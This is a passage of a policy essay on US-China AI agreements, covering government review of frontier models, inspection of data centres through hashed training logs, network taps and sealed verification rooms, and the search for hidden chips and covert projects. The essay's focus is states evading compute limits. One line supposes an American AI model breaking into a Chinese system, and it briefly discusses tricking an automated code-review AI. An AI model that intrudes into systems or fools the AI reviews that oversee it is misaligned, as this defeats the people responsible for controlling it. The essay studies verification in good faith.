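How much a review would reduce the American lead depends on what it delays. A 30-day review would take up one month of a public lead of four to nine months, or between a ninth and a quarter of it. The 90 days in the earlier draft would have taken up between a third and three-quarters. If every American model came out a month late, the public gap would shrink by one month in total, not by another month with each release. Developers could keep training and using their models in the meantime, so the gap between the best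 models that exist might not shrink at all. Chinese companies would also have to wait longer to copy the new models' answers. A short review that doesn't stop research would therefore hurt sales more than national position. A long review, or one that stopped internal use, could do more damage to national position.

Leaks are a more serious worry. A foreign intelligence service could recruit or hack any examiner with access to a company's systems. IFP says that a well-resourced state can already steal model weights and that companies can't currently prevent it, so examiners would add to an existing weakness. Governments can limit the extra risk by testing models on the developer's machines without copying the weights. The most sensitive work could be done in a highly secure government data centre, which RAND has estimated would cost $37–50 million as a small demonstration and $277–345 million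 at full scale.

If the government kept a registry of chips and the audit findings on every laboratory in one place, a rival that stole them would learn what else to steal and which buildings to attack. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar problem with weapons inspections, where the rival gets the information by treaty instead of by theft. The US government has failed to protect sensitive records before. In 2015 it admitted that hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. It would be safer for companies to keep the detailed records and for examiners to read them on site and send only short findings to Washington.

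Officials could also misuse what they learn, for example by favouring some companies over others. Amodei and IFP both ask for safeguards against this. The current framework's secrecy makes favouritism harder to detect.

The reply to all these objections is that a government that doesn't know what its own laboratories are doing can neither protect a lead nor bargain with it. The first half is plainly right. Public tests leave out unreleased models, so without reports from the companies Washington does not know how large its lead is, or whether theft has already ended it. Bargaining depends on such reports too. For example, Trump and Xi agreed to open a channel for AI incidents in September, but Washington cannot use it to warn Beijing about an American model that has broken into a Chinese system if the company responsible takes two months to notice, or never has to report it. A Chinese negotiator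 would also want to know how the American government could promise that OpenAI or Google would keep to a limit, when the government currently has no legal means of finding out whether they had.

Monitoring its own companies would not show the United States whether Chinese companies were keeping to the same limit. But it could offer to let China inspect American data centres using methods it had already tried at home, and ask for the same in return.

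## How could inspectors check a rival's data centres without learning its secrets?

Before the United States or China let the other's inspectors into its data centres, the two governments would have to agree on what the inspections should confirm, because that determines how much the inspectors need to see. Inspectors can count chips by walking round the building. To confirm that nobody used those chips to train a forbidden model, they need evidence about months of calculations, including the model weights, training methods and customers' data that AI companies guard most closely. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security therefore applies fully here, though software may be able to ease it in ways that were not available to missile inspectors.

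### What the host would have to prove

The table gives four claims that the host, meaning the side whose data centre is under inspection, might have to prove.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Secrets in that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| This site holds 30,000 chips | A visit or live video tour, serial numbers | Location and capacity |
| No training run here exceeded 10²⁶ operations | An accurate and complete record of what all the chips did | Training methods, data, weights |
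| This model passed the agreed tests before anyone used it | The model, run on the test questions, and proof that users get the same model | Weights, and the questions themselves |
| These chips serve users and never train models | Records of network traffic, or slow connections that make training impractical | Customers' prompts |

The first claim is the easiest to check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections and live tours in which an auditor tells the person with the camera where to go, and rates both as relatively established. Governments could also send inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that visits to data centres could start now, but that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. An inspector can count the chips during a visit but can't tell what they will compute afterwards.

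A size limit is much harder to verify because the host has to prove that something did not happen. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the fullest account of the problem, divides it into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared work took place as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large job, and that the host has no undeclared data centres. A cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so the system is only about as good as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 30% of hidden sites, a sensible cheat would build a hidden site. Finding hidden sites takes different methods from inspecting declared ones.

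Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale work, which they define as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. They do not examine whether a rule achieves its purpose. For example, inspectors might prove that a model passed its tests, but the model could still be dangerous if the tests were poor.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification. Each layer is a group of similar methods that could, if fully developed, cover all four tasks on its own. Three layers are technical and three rely on people.

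| Layer | How it works | Hardware that inspectors must trust | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the programs and data they run | The host's own AI chips | Limited versions on sale, probably breakable | Flaws may be impossible to repair without new chips |
| Network taps | Devices on the cables sample the traffic, for comparison with the declared work | The taps, which both sides vet | Small pilots | The fastest links are very hard to tap |
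| Analog sensors and re-running | Meters measure power use, and separate computers repeat samples of the work | The meters and the separate computers | Small pilots, with unsolved problems | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | None | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know, and their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff on agreed subjects | None | Could start soon | Staff may lie successfully |
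| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted signals | None belonging to the host | Already in use | Hard to show the evidence to others |

The chips' own security features would give inspectors the clearest view. Secure boot, for example, prevents a chip from starting without approved basic software, which could then keep a signed record of everything the chip does. But inspectors would be relying on equipment that the host controls and may have designed. Chinese inspectors would have to trust Nvidia, which their government has accused of hiding backdoors in its chips, and American inspectors would have to trust Huawei. Such features also have a poor security record. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies. Replacing 4 million insecure chips at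 $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Taps and sensors avoid this problem because engineers can design them purely for security and add them to existing chips. A tap next to a chip would intercept nearly everything, but it would have to handle about a terabyte of data per second on connections whose design the manufacturer keeps secret. A tap between servers would handle perhaps a tenth of that, which would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a sample. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that taps may also conflict with the strictest security standards for AI companies, because of what those standards require for encrypted traffic.

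Power meters are simpler but less informative. A chip may use anything from under 1% to around 90% of its computing capacity, depending on the job and how well engineers have programmed it, and power use does not directly show the percentage. Inspectors would instead look for suspicious signs, such as declared work that took longer or used more electricity than expected. One meter per rack would be cheaper than one per chip, but would make it easier to hide a job.

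The three layers that rely on people are close to ready because they need no new technology. They work best when many people would have to keep a violation secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to its first Gemini models. These numbers will fall if AI takes over more of the research. Reporting a violation to foreign inspectors is also much riskier than reporting one's employer to a domestic regulator. An engineer who revealed a secret state project could go to prison in either country, so both governments would have to guarantee in advance that staff could speak to inspectors about violations.

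Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent. Three independent layers that each miss 40% of violations would together miss only 6.4%, but the figure would be higher if the layers shared a weakness, as some do. A small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblowing and interviews, and all the technical layers need computers that can analyse the evidence safely. But tampering with chips or taps takes people, some of whom might reveal it.

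### The Oxford report

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford University report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, reached broadly similar conclusions in July 2025, the same month Baker and colleagues published theirs. Harack and colleagues deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that developers could spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms would improve quickly, that armies and spy agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work.

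On these assumptions, they judged that countries could not verify rules about computing in data centres if an agreement started immediately, but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme combines simple monitoring devices inside ordinary data centres with a special data centre, verified by both sides, that analyses the evidence without revealing it. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons, and expected verification there to remain limited even after five years. Agreements to pool resources for a shared project seemed verifiable immediately.

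The two reports differ mainly in emphasis. The Oxford team stresses that verification needs no speculative advances, while Baker and colleagues stress that a determined state could probably get round the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. Both can be right, since a method may rest on well-understood principles and still fail against an attacker who has years to study it. The reports' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, co-wrote both.

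### Checking one training run

Suppose an American company declares a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the limit set by a treaty, and Chinese inspectors want to verify this. The run takes 30,000 H200 chips about 100 days.

Training adjusts the model's weights in many small steps. Every hour, the company saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and records the code and data it has used since the last checkpoint. After 100 days, the log has 2,400 one-hour segments.

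**Commitment.** The company puts each part of the log through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single number in the file produces a different hash. Nobody can feasibly work out the file from its hash, or construct a different file with the same hash. The company sends each hash to the inspectors as soon as it saves the checkpoint, but keeps the log. The inspectors learn nothing about the model from the hashes, but the company can no longer rewrite the log without their noticing.

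**Challenge.** After the run, the inspectors choose 60 of the 2,400 segments at random, so the company could not have known which ones to prepare.

**Re-running.** The company loads the chosen segments into a secured facility, ideally on its own premises. Computers there first check that the files match the hashes. Then, starting from each segment's first checkpoint, they repeat the hour of training with the declared code and data and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The inspectors learn only whether the segments passed these checks.

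A company fails the check if a file is missing or doesn't match its hash. A re-run that gives a different result is harder to interpret. Chips round off numbers as they calculate, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, so an honest re-run may not match exactly. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya argues that re-runs of a finished model's answers can match to the last digit if the host records a few details, such as the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chips handled together. For training, Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which random differences between honest runs were small compared with the signs of cheating, so inspectors could set a tolerance.

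A match isn't conclusive, because a company might construct a log that passes the re-run without having done the training it describes. Baker and colleagues therefore add further conditions. For example, random numbers that the company can't control could set the model's starting weights and the order of the training data, and inspectors could test whether each checkpoint shows signs of having memorised the data it was just trained on, as a real one should. These conditions rule out the known tricks, but no one has proved that they rule out every possible trick. The order of the data also can't be fixed in advance when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common for today's reasoning models.

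The inspectors also need to know what else the chips did. Over 100 days, 30,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. If the declared run should have needed only 50 million, the company has to account for the other 22 million. Power meters and taps can help inspectors check that account.

### How many segments are enough?

If a fraction *p* of the segments is false and inspectors check *n* of them at random, the chance that they find at least one false segment is

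1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table gives the results for three levels of cheating.

| Segments checked | 0.1% of the log false | 1% false | 5% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 60 | 6% | 45% | 95% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The number of checks needed depends on how small a false share of the log inspectors want to catch, and hardly at all on the size of the run. Sixty checks work about as well on a run ten times as large, so Cankaya thinks sampling can still take little work as data centres grow. But the formula assumes that checking a false segment always exposes it. If a check exposes a false segment only half the time, the chance that 60 checks catch a log that is 5% false falls from 95% to 78%. Random sampling can also easily miss a log that is false at a single point, so Baker and colleagues recommend running some quick tests on every segment.

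By inventing 5% of its log, the company would free 3.6 million chip-hours, enough for a secret training run of about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is far below the limit. But if training becomes ten times more efficient each year, as the Institute for Progress estimates it may, the same number of chip-hours a year later could produce the same result as a run at half the limit today. Inspectors would then have to check more segments every year to give the same assurance.

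Checking also takes time. Each one-hour segment takes 30,000 chip-hours to check, so 60 segments take 1.8 million, or 2.5% of the original run. A secured facility with 1,000 similar chips would need 75 days. If the company saved a checkpoint every six minutes instead of every hour, each segment would be a tenth as long and 60 checks would take seven and a half days, but the company would have to store ten times as many checkpoints. The inspectors could also start during the run, provided they checked only segments that the company had already committed to.

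False alarms could do as much damage as missed violations. If one honest check in a thousand fails because of a faulty chip or a software error, 10,000 checks a month will produce ten false alarms. Treating each as a violation would soon end the agreement, but if inspectors got used to dismissing them, a cheat could pass off a real violation as a malfunction. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical faults beforehand and to agree on how an investigation would proceed. The host would disclose more at each stage until they found the cause.

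### How nuclear inspectors kept secrets

Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem since the Cold War. An inspector who wants to confirm that a container holds a real warhead can measure its radiation, but a detailed measurement reveals how the warhead works. The scientists therefore developed the information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, analyses it inside a sealed system and shows the inspector only a result such as a green or red light. One American design, CIVET, used simple computers that both sides could examine and software that they would write together. Another, TRIS, only compared a compressed radiation reading with a stored one in an isolated unit.

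The secured facility for AI applies the same idea to a training log. As Lawfare describes it, one side runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other sees only the result but can be sure that the first used the right program and data. For a model that must pass a safety test before release, the result could be one word, and the facility could hide the test questions from the host and the model's weights from the inspectors. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a small version with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. It used existing chip security features, which were enough for partners who broadly trusted each other.

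Experience with nuclear inspections is less encouraging about the equipment. According to Cankaya, three decades of work have produced only extremely simple electronic devices that rival states both trust, because there is no generally accepted way to prove that a circuit contains no hidden flaw. No treaty has made information barriers a routine part of warhead inspection. A computer that can re-run the training of a frontier model is far more complicated than a radiation detector, so building one jointly and examining every part seems hopeless for now.

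Cankaya proposes that, instead of sharing computers, the host, the inspectors and a third party each bring their own machines, made by different suppliers, to the same sealed room. All the machines receive the same files and run the same checks, and nothing leaves the room unless their answers agree. The host would see at once if the inspectors' machine sent out anything other than the agreed answer, so the inspectors could not use it to steal secrets unnoticed. To fake a pass, the host would have to make a machine it did not build produce a false result.

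Both sides still have to trust the parts that carry data between the machines, but these can be very simple. An optical splitter, which copies a signal so that both sides see the same thing, is essentially two glass fibres fused together, and an expert can check it with a microscope. The taps in the data centre work on the same principle. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which taps on every cable between a cluster and the outside world send out only hashes of the traffic. In Cankaya's fuller design, the host calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which shows that the tap has sent nothing else.

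Cryptography might eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. With a zero-knowledge proof, the host could prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model. The obstacle is the computing time these proofs require. In one test that Cankaya cites, proving a single pass of a fairly small model over about 2,000 tokens took 803 seconds on a chip that would normally do the calculation in less than a second.

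### What would still leak, and to whom?

Inspectors would learn some things even if everything worked. They would know where the declared data centres are and how many chips they hold. If the host labelled its hashes so that inspectors could choose sensible samples, the labels would show when it was training models and when it was serving customers. The inspectors' machine could also be programmed to leak information through deliberately faulty verdicts. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree on a maximum number of faults and investigate if there are more.

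Equipment can also leak data through radio waves, sound and small changes in power use. Cankaya thinks shielding and jamming could plausibly keep this leakage from a data centre below a few kilobits per second, but not at zero. At one kilobit per second, the weights of a 400-billion-weight model, stored at two bytes each, would take about 200 years to leak, but a 50-kilobyte description of a new training method would take less than seven minutes. That rate may be acceptable in the main data centre, where the aim is to stop the host from running hidden jobs and sending out the results. In the secured facility, where the inspectors' own machines handle the host's secrets, even a few bits could matter. That facility might fill only three racks, so it would be much easier to shield than a whole data centre.

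China would gain more than the United States from a leak of technical secrets. It is several months behind and short of compute, so a more efficient training method would be especially valuable to it. The leading American models are also closed, while most Chinese weights can already be downloaded, so American companies would learn less from them. The United States would gain more from the chip counts. Learning how many working chips Huawei makes and how many smuggled Nvidia chips China has would help it tighten its export controls. Each country would also get a list of targets in the other. Baker and colleagues think this risk is manageable, pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

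These different fears could make a bargain easier or harder. American negotiators would care most about the security of the sealed room, and Chinese negotiators about who saw the totals. Engineers can keep improving the sealed room, but an agreement that limits compute can hardly keep the totals secret from the other party.

### How much of this exists?

Baker and colleagues write that most of the technical problems they list were getting little or no attention in early 2025. They mention $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on monitoring devices attached to AI chips, and another $2–10 million expected from funding announced in 2025 for related hardware, not all of it for verification.

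Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* describes two projects under way by mid-2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is operating a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods and publishes its findings, including failures. This is the builders' own account, and a rack is a very small part of a frontier data centre, but Lucid's site has what the field most needed, an independent team of attackers.

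Cankaya identifies many gaps. Nobody has built the complete system, even on a small scale. Taps need a filter that removes hidden signals from network traffic, and the best existing version runs on a commercial switch that rival states probably wouldn't trust. Engineers don't yet know whether simple optical splitters will work on the fastest connections inside a cluster. Shielded enclosures exist for spy agencies, but manufacturers make the necessary power filters in small numbers and largely by hand.

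Methods for checking a finished model's answers are more developed than methods for checking how a company trained it. Cankaya has reproduced a small model's calculations exactly in software, and groups of a few hundred chips can answer users without sending much data to the rest of the data centre. Training links far more chips together, so inspectors must either monitor the whole cluster as one unit or tap its fastest connections. A comment in the online discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* suggests starting with deployed models and auditing new ones after training until methods for checking training itself are ready. That would work quite well for a rule requiring tests before use, but it would be much less useful for a limit on the size of training runs, because inspectors would check a run only after it had finished.

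Estimates of the time needed depend on the kind of system people have in mind. The Oxford report gives "a few years" in its summary and uses five in its detailed ratings. Cankaya aims to design a system from parts already in production that takes weeks or months to install, but that excludes the time needed to prove that it works. If both governments paid for the work, one to two years might be enough for a basic system that checked deployed models at a few declared sites. A system for verifying a hostile state's large training runs would probably take longer, and much of the extra time would be spent having skilled attackers try to break the equipment. The shortage of specialists could delay both.

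The experts also disagree about which technology to build. Baker and colleagues think that security features in AI chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Cankaya would give up on chips that both rivals trust and work on cross-checking instead. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection, doubt that inspection can avoid exposing military and commercial secrets while the same AI systems serve both purposes. Nobody has yet tested the sealed room against a state's intelligence service, so their doubt remains unresolved, though it applies more to inspectors reading code than to machines that return one word.

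Chinese researchers have joined the discussion. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from both countries and published on 24 November, examines what the two governments could verify together and where the limits lie. Such work helps diplomacy, and each side will also trust a design sooner if its own engineers have had the chance to attack it.

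If governments wanted a limit before the technology was ready, they could use a much cruder method. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off chips when inspectors can't be sure what they are doing, and inspectors to keep confirming that the chips stay off. It would also allow limits on the speed of connections between chips, so that a data centre could still run models for users but could not train a large one. Inspectors can confirm that a machine is off without seeing any weights or data. But the owner loses the use of hardware worth billions of dollars, so both governments have a strong financial reason to pay for better methods first.

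## Could a secret AI project escape detection?

Inspecting declared data centres, or even switching them off, does not affect chips that a government never declared. A secret project using those chips would still need a building, a power supply and skilled people, all of which leave traces. Smaller projects leave fainter traces, and better algorithms keep reducing the size at which a project becomes dangerous.

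Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcing a compute limit into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because the other tasks concern chips inspectors already know about. Yet the eight earlier proposals they compared focused on monitored chips.

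### Following the chips from the factory

Inspectors can work out how many chips are missing by taking the number ever made and subtracting those that owners have declared or scrapped. Nuclear inspectors did something similar in South Africa in the early 1990s, when they compared the country's declared stock of highly enriched uranium with years of records from the plant that had made it. The method suits AI chips because their supply chain is narrow. For example, only three companies make the high-speed memory they need.

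Koopmanschap and Barten describe Epoch AI's attempt at such a count from public sources. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show which building it is in, and the data centres Epoch has identified house only 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work would still leave roughly a million chips, or about 5%, unaccounted for.

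An error of just 1% in the chip total would be 200,000 chips, nearly seven times the 30,000 H200s that could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. For China the error is probably well above 1%. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling had probably been large enough to undermine American export controls significantly, and smuggled chips don't appear in sales records under their real owners. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* treats the country's total as an open question and adds up the chips China could have obtained by every route. A companion article estimates how many China would need to train and serve its models.

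An agreement would make the count of chips more accurate, because inspectors could read the records of Chinese factories as well as American ones. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres also contain many other specialised components. Inspectors could check the records of the companies that supply these components, which might reveal a site missing from the chip sales records.

### How large a site is hard to hide?

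Analysts often measure compute in units of Nvidia's H100, an older relative of the H200 that uses about the same amount of power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), or 1.3 kilowatts each. The 30,000 chips in the example would therefore draw

30,000 × 1.3 kW = 39 MW,

about as much as 30,000 American homes, and cooling them would take more. Nearly all of this power turns into heat. The operator has to get rid of it with large cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph, and infrared images may show the heat itself.

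The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's findings for sites of different sizes, with the power worked out at 1.3 kilowatts per chip.

| Chips (H100 equivalents) | Power | If nobody tries to hide the site | If a state tries to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Easy to find | Difficult to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Satellites find most such sites | May well escape notice |
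| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Hard to tell from an ordinary building | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | Nothing distinctive to see from outside | Harder still |

The number of candidates also grows quickly as sites get smaller. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough for inspectors to visit every one. It has between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use that much electricity. Utility records can help tell them apart, because a data centre draws almost the same power day and night, but foreign inspectors would need the host country's cooperation to see those records.

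The evidence for the 10 MW threshold is weak and comes mainly from one researcher's image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies have better images and may do better. Epoch AI's searches, however, rely partly on publicity, and it told 404 Media (*Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*) that sites below 100 MW are less likely to be publicised. It also said that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who is using the computers inside.

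A site therefore becomes hard to hide at between about 10 and 130 MW, depending on how hard the host tries to hide it. The 39 MW example falls inside that range, so a limit of 10²⁶ operations could be hard to enforce. Newer chips will make enforcement harder, since performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. After three years, the same run would need less than 10 MW. But this would help a hidden project only if it could get the newer chips, which is a strong reason to monitor chip factories closely from the first day of an agreement.

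### Spies, satellites and defectors

Governments could also look for data centres with the satellites and other national technical means that the superpowers used to count missiles. SALT I banned both interference with these tools and deliberate concealment that would impede them. A similar clause in an AI agreement would make hiding a large data centre a violation, so inspectors would not have to prove what its chips had computed.

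Intelligence agencies have sometimes found secret sites in time. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, two years before the plant began enriching. But outsiders rarely hear about sites that agencies miss unless someone defects, as a scientist from the Soviet biological weapons programme did.

Experts disagree about whether a project spread over many small sites could stay hidden. Baker and colleagues warn that developers are getting better at training models this way, which makes searching for large buildings less effective. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. MIRI campaigns for a halt, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but a scattered project does give investigators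 more sites to find and more people who might talk.

Combining several detection methods also makes a secret project harder to hide, especially if it runs for years. Suppose satellites, sales records and informants each have an independent 20% chance per year of exposing a project. The chance that at least one of them does is 49% in the first year and 87% within three years. At those rates, a project that needs six months would probably finish unnoticed, but one that needs a decade would almost certainly be caught.

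### How much could a hidden project achieve?

The most detailed estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, which modelled covert projects for *AI 2040*, its plan for the United States and China to delay superintelligence by agreement. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write *AI 2040*, the team estimates that the two governments could locate about 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret military project using all the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

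The AI Futures Project estimates, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Astral Codex Ten applies the percentage to China's own chips instead, which understates how much of its compute China could hide. China has only 8 or 9% of the world's compute today, so 1.4% of the world's total would be about a sixth of China's. Inspectors would then have located about 84% of China's chips, rather than the 98.5% that Astral Codex Ten's reading implies, and might reasonably be less confident as a result.

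In *AI 2040*, the pause begins in 2030, when the leading companies are about a year from superintelligence, but the hidden Chinese project takes until about 2044 to finish that year's work. When a participant in the online discussion asked why, a member of the team answered that the project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents, while the world has about 200 million and uses half of them for AI research. The hidden project therefore has 1/200 of the compute that the open projects had for research. If speed were proportional to compute, the project would need 200 years. A time of 14 years implies that speed is roughly proportional to the square root of compute, since √200 is about 14. The team's actual model is more complicated, but this rule gives a sense of how sensitive the result is.

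The hidden project in this example has 0.25% of the world's compute, a sixth of the 1.5% that Astral Codex Ten mentions. The next table applies the square-root rule to larger shares. One column assumes that a project with 1.5% needs 12 years, in line with Astral Codex Ten's account. The other assumes that a project with 0.25% needs 14 years, as in the scenario.

| Hidden share of world compute | Years needed, if 1.5% takes 12 | Years needed, if 0.25% takes 14 |
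|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 12 | 5.7 |
| 3% | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| 7.5% | 5.4 | 2.6 |

These figures are rough, but they show that "more than a decade" is not a safe planning assumption. If the hidden share were 5%, which is about what Koopmanschap and Barten think public sources might leave unexplained, the period would shrink to between three and seven years. However, the million chips in their estimate have many owners, and most are probably in ordinary commercial use.

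A larger stock of chips would also be easier to find. At today's numbers, 1.5% of the world's chips is about 300,000, which would draw roughly 390 MW if each used as much power as an H100. Five times as many would draw nearly 2,000 MW, the output of two large nuclear reactors. The AI Futures Project's range covers only what China could divert before the agreement, not the chance that spies would find the project later.

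The estimate is more optimistic because it also assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that few new AI discoveries reach the hidden project. It assumes, too, that the pause begins before AI systems do most AI research, because the team considers covert projects much more worrying after that. The team says many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and that they remain substantially uncertain.

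Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told 80,000 Hours in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a small hidden team would have too little leftover compute to pose much of a threat within a couple of years, though it could do a great deal over decades. He also argued that anyone who believes a small project could reach superintelligence in two years should believe that today's companies, with far more compute, could do it in a few months, which would make having no agreement even more dangerous.

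This is a good reason to prefer an agreement to an open race, but it's less reassuring about the agreement itself, because the large companies would hold back while the hidden project would not. If a small project could succeed in two years, the other side would have to find it within that time and still be able to respond.

### Better algorithms make hidden chips more dangerous

The estimates depend heavily on how fast algorithms improve. A project that hid 1.5% of the world's chips and never obtained another would need algorithms about 67 times more efficient to match what all the world's chips can do with today's methods. If training becomes ten times more efficient each year, as the Institute for Progress thinks it may, the project would get there in less than two years. At a threefold yearly improvement it would take nearly four years, and at 1.5-fold more than ten.

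Faster progress in algorithms would also shrink the buildings inspectors must find. If algorithms became ten times more efficient in a year, a training run that needs 30,000 chips and 39 MW today would need 3,000 chips and about 4 MW next year, well below the size that satellites can reliably detect. Astral Codex Ten warns that once a dangerous AI needs only hardware that a university might own, no agreement between governments that distrust each other could work, because either could hide a few scattered supercomputers.

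*AI 2040* proposes to postpone this by slowing progress in algorithms and getting most progress from more compute in monitored data centres. Inspectors can keep track of that compute, but they can't take back an algorithm once it has leaked to a secret project.

### Can governments verify limits on research?

A durable halt might therefore have to restrict research as well as chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), who works at MIRI, asks how governments could check such restrictions but doesn't say exactly which research they should ban. Scher considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, a known company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, and academics with few resources.

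Small experiments are practically impossible to find. Scher cites an analysis of the improvements used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with fewer than eight H100 equivalents, which fit in a single server. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and some of the most important improvements bring their full benefit only in large training runs. Researchers therefore often need many more chips to test whether an idea advances the frontier, which makes them easier to find.

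Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups, though a few of them prevent violations rather than verify compliance.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants | Investigators must first suspect someone |
| Declared companies | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, records of research plans | Staff may do the banned work elsewhere |
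| Declared chips | 5 | Checks for new methods in training runs, filters on what users ask AI to do | Cover only chips that inspectors know about |
| Spread of capability | 3 | Better security for algorithms and model weights | Determined states can probably steal them |

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence are the best ways to find secret projects. Countries could agree to pay informants and offer asylum to them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The number of people worth watching is manageable, perhaps tens of thousands. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

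At declared companies, an AI system could read all the code and report only possible violations, so inspectors would not see trade secrets. Inspectors would need to know that the system had read everything and that nobody had tricked it. They could also test a company's models for improvements that its declared work could not explain, but researchers cannot yet predict capabilities well enough for such an improvement to prove a violation.

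The most promising idea may be to review every large training run on declared chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret project could invent a better algorithm on a few hidden chips but would probably want a large data centre to make full use of it. If it used a declared data centre, reviewers might notice that the method was new and ask where it came from. They would see nothing if the project had enough hidden chips to train the model on those instead.

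Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and automated research would make them harder to deal with. Today a secret project needs chips and rare experts, who may confess or defect. Once AI can do the research, the project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Governments could monitor AI systems doing research more closely than human researchers without raising the same legal and moral objections, but only on computers they had already found. Scher is uncertain how easy it would be to verify research restrictions, and warns that governments could misuse some of these monitoring tools for surveillance or political repression.

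### Does open research help the cheat?

*AI 2040* would have companies publish how they train their models, and some critics think this is the plan's weakest point. One participant in the online discussion argued that if researchers can communicate freely, somebody will probably discover and publish an algorithm that can run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on giant data centres useless. This critic would make it a crime to spread advanced AI research, allow only people with security clearances to see it, and station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another participant objected that publication can't be reversed if it turns out to be a mistake.

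Defenders of openness reply that companies would have less reason to hunt for new algorithms if they could not keep them secret. They also reply that most progress in algorithms depends on scale, so published ideas would be worth less to a project with few chips. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a reader asks whether a radically new design could rescue a secret project, and the answer is that such leaps have been rare at low levels of compute. But that record comes from a period when researchers had more and more compute and less need to economise, so it may not be a good guide to a world that limited compute.

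If officials from both countries sat in every laboratory, both governments would learn about a dangerously efficient algorithm, and each could run it on chips hidden from the other. The critic conceded that this would still be very bad news, but valued the delay.

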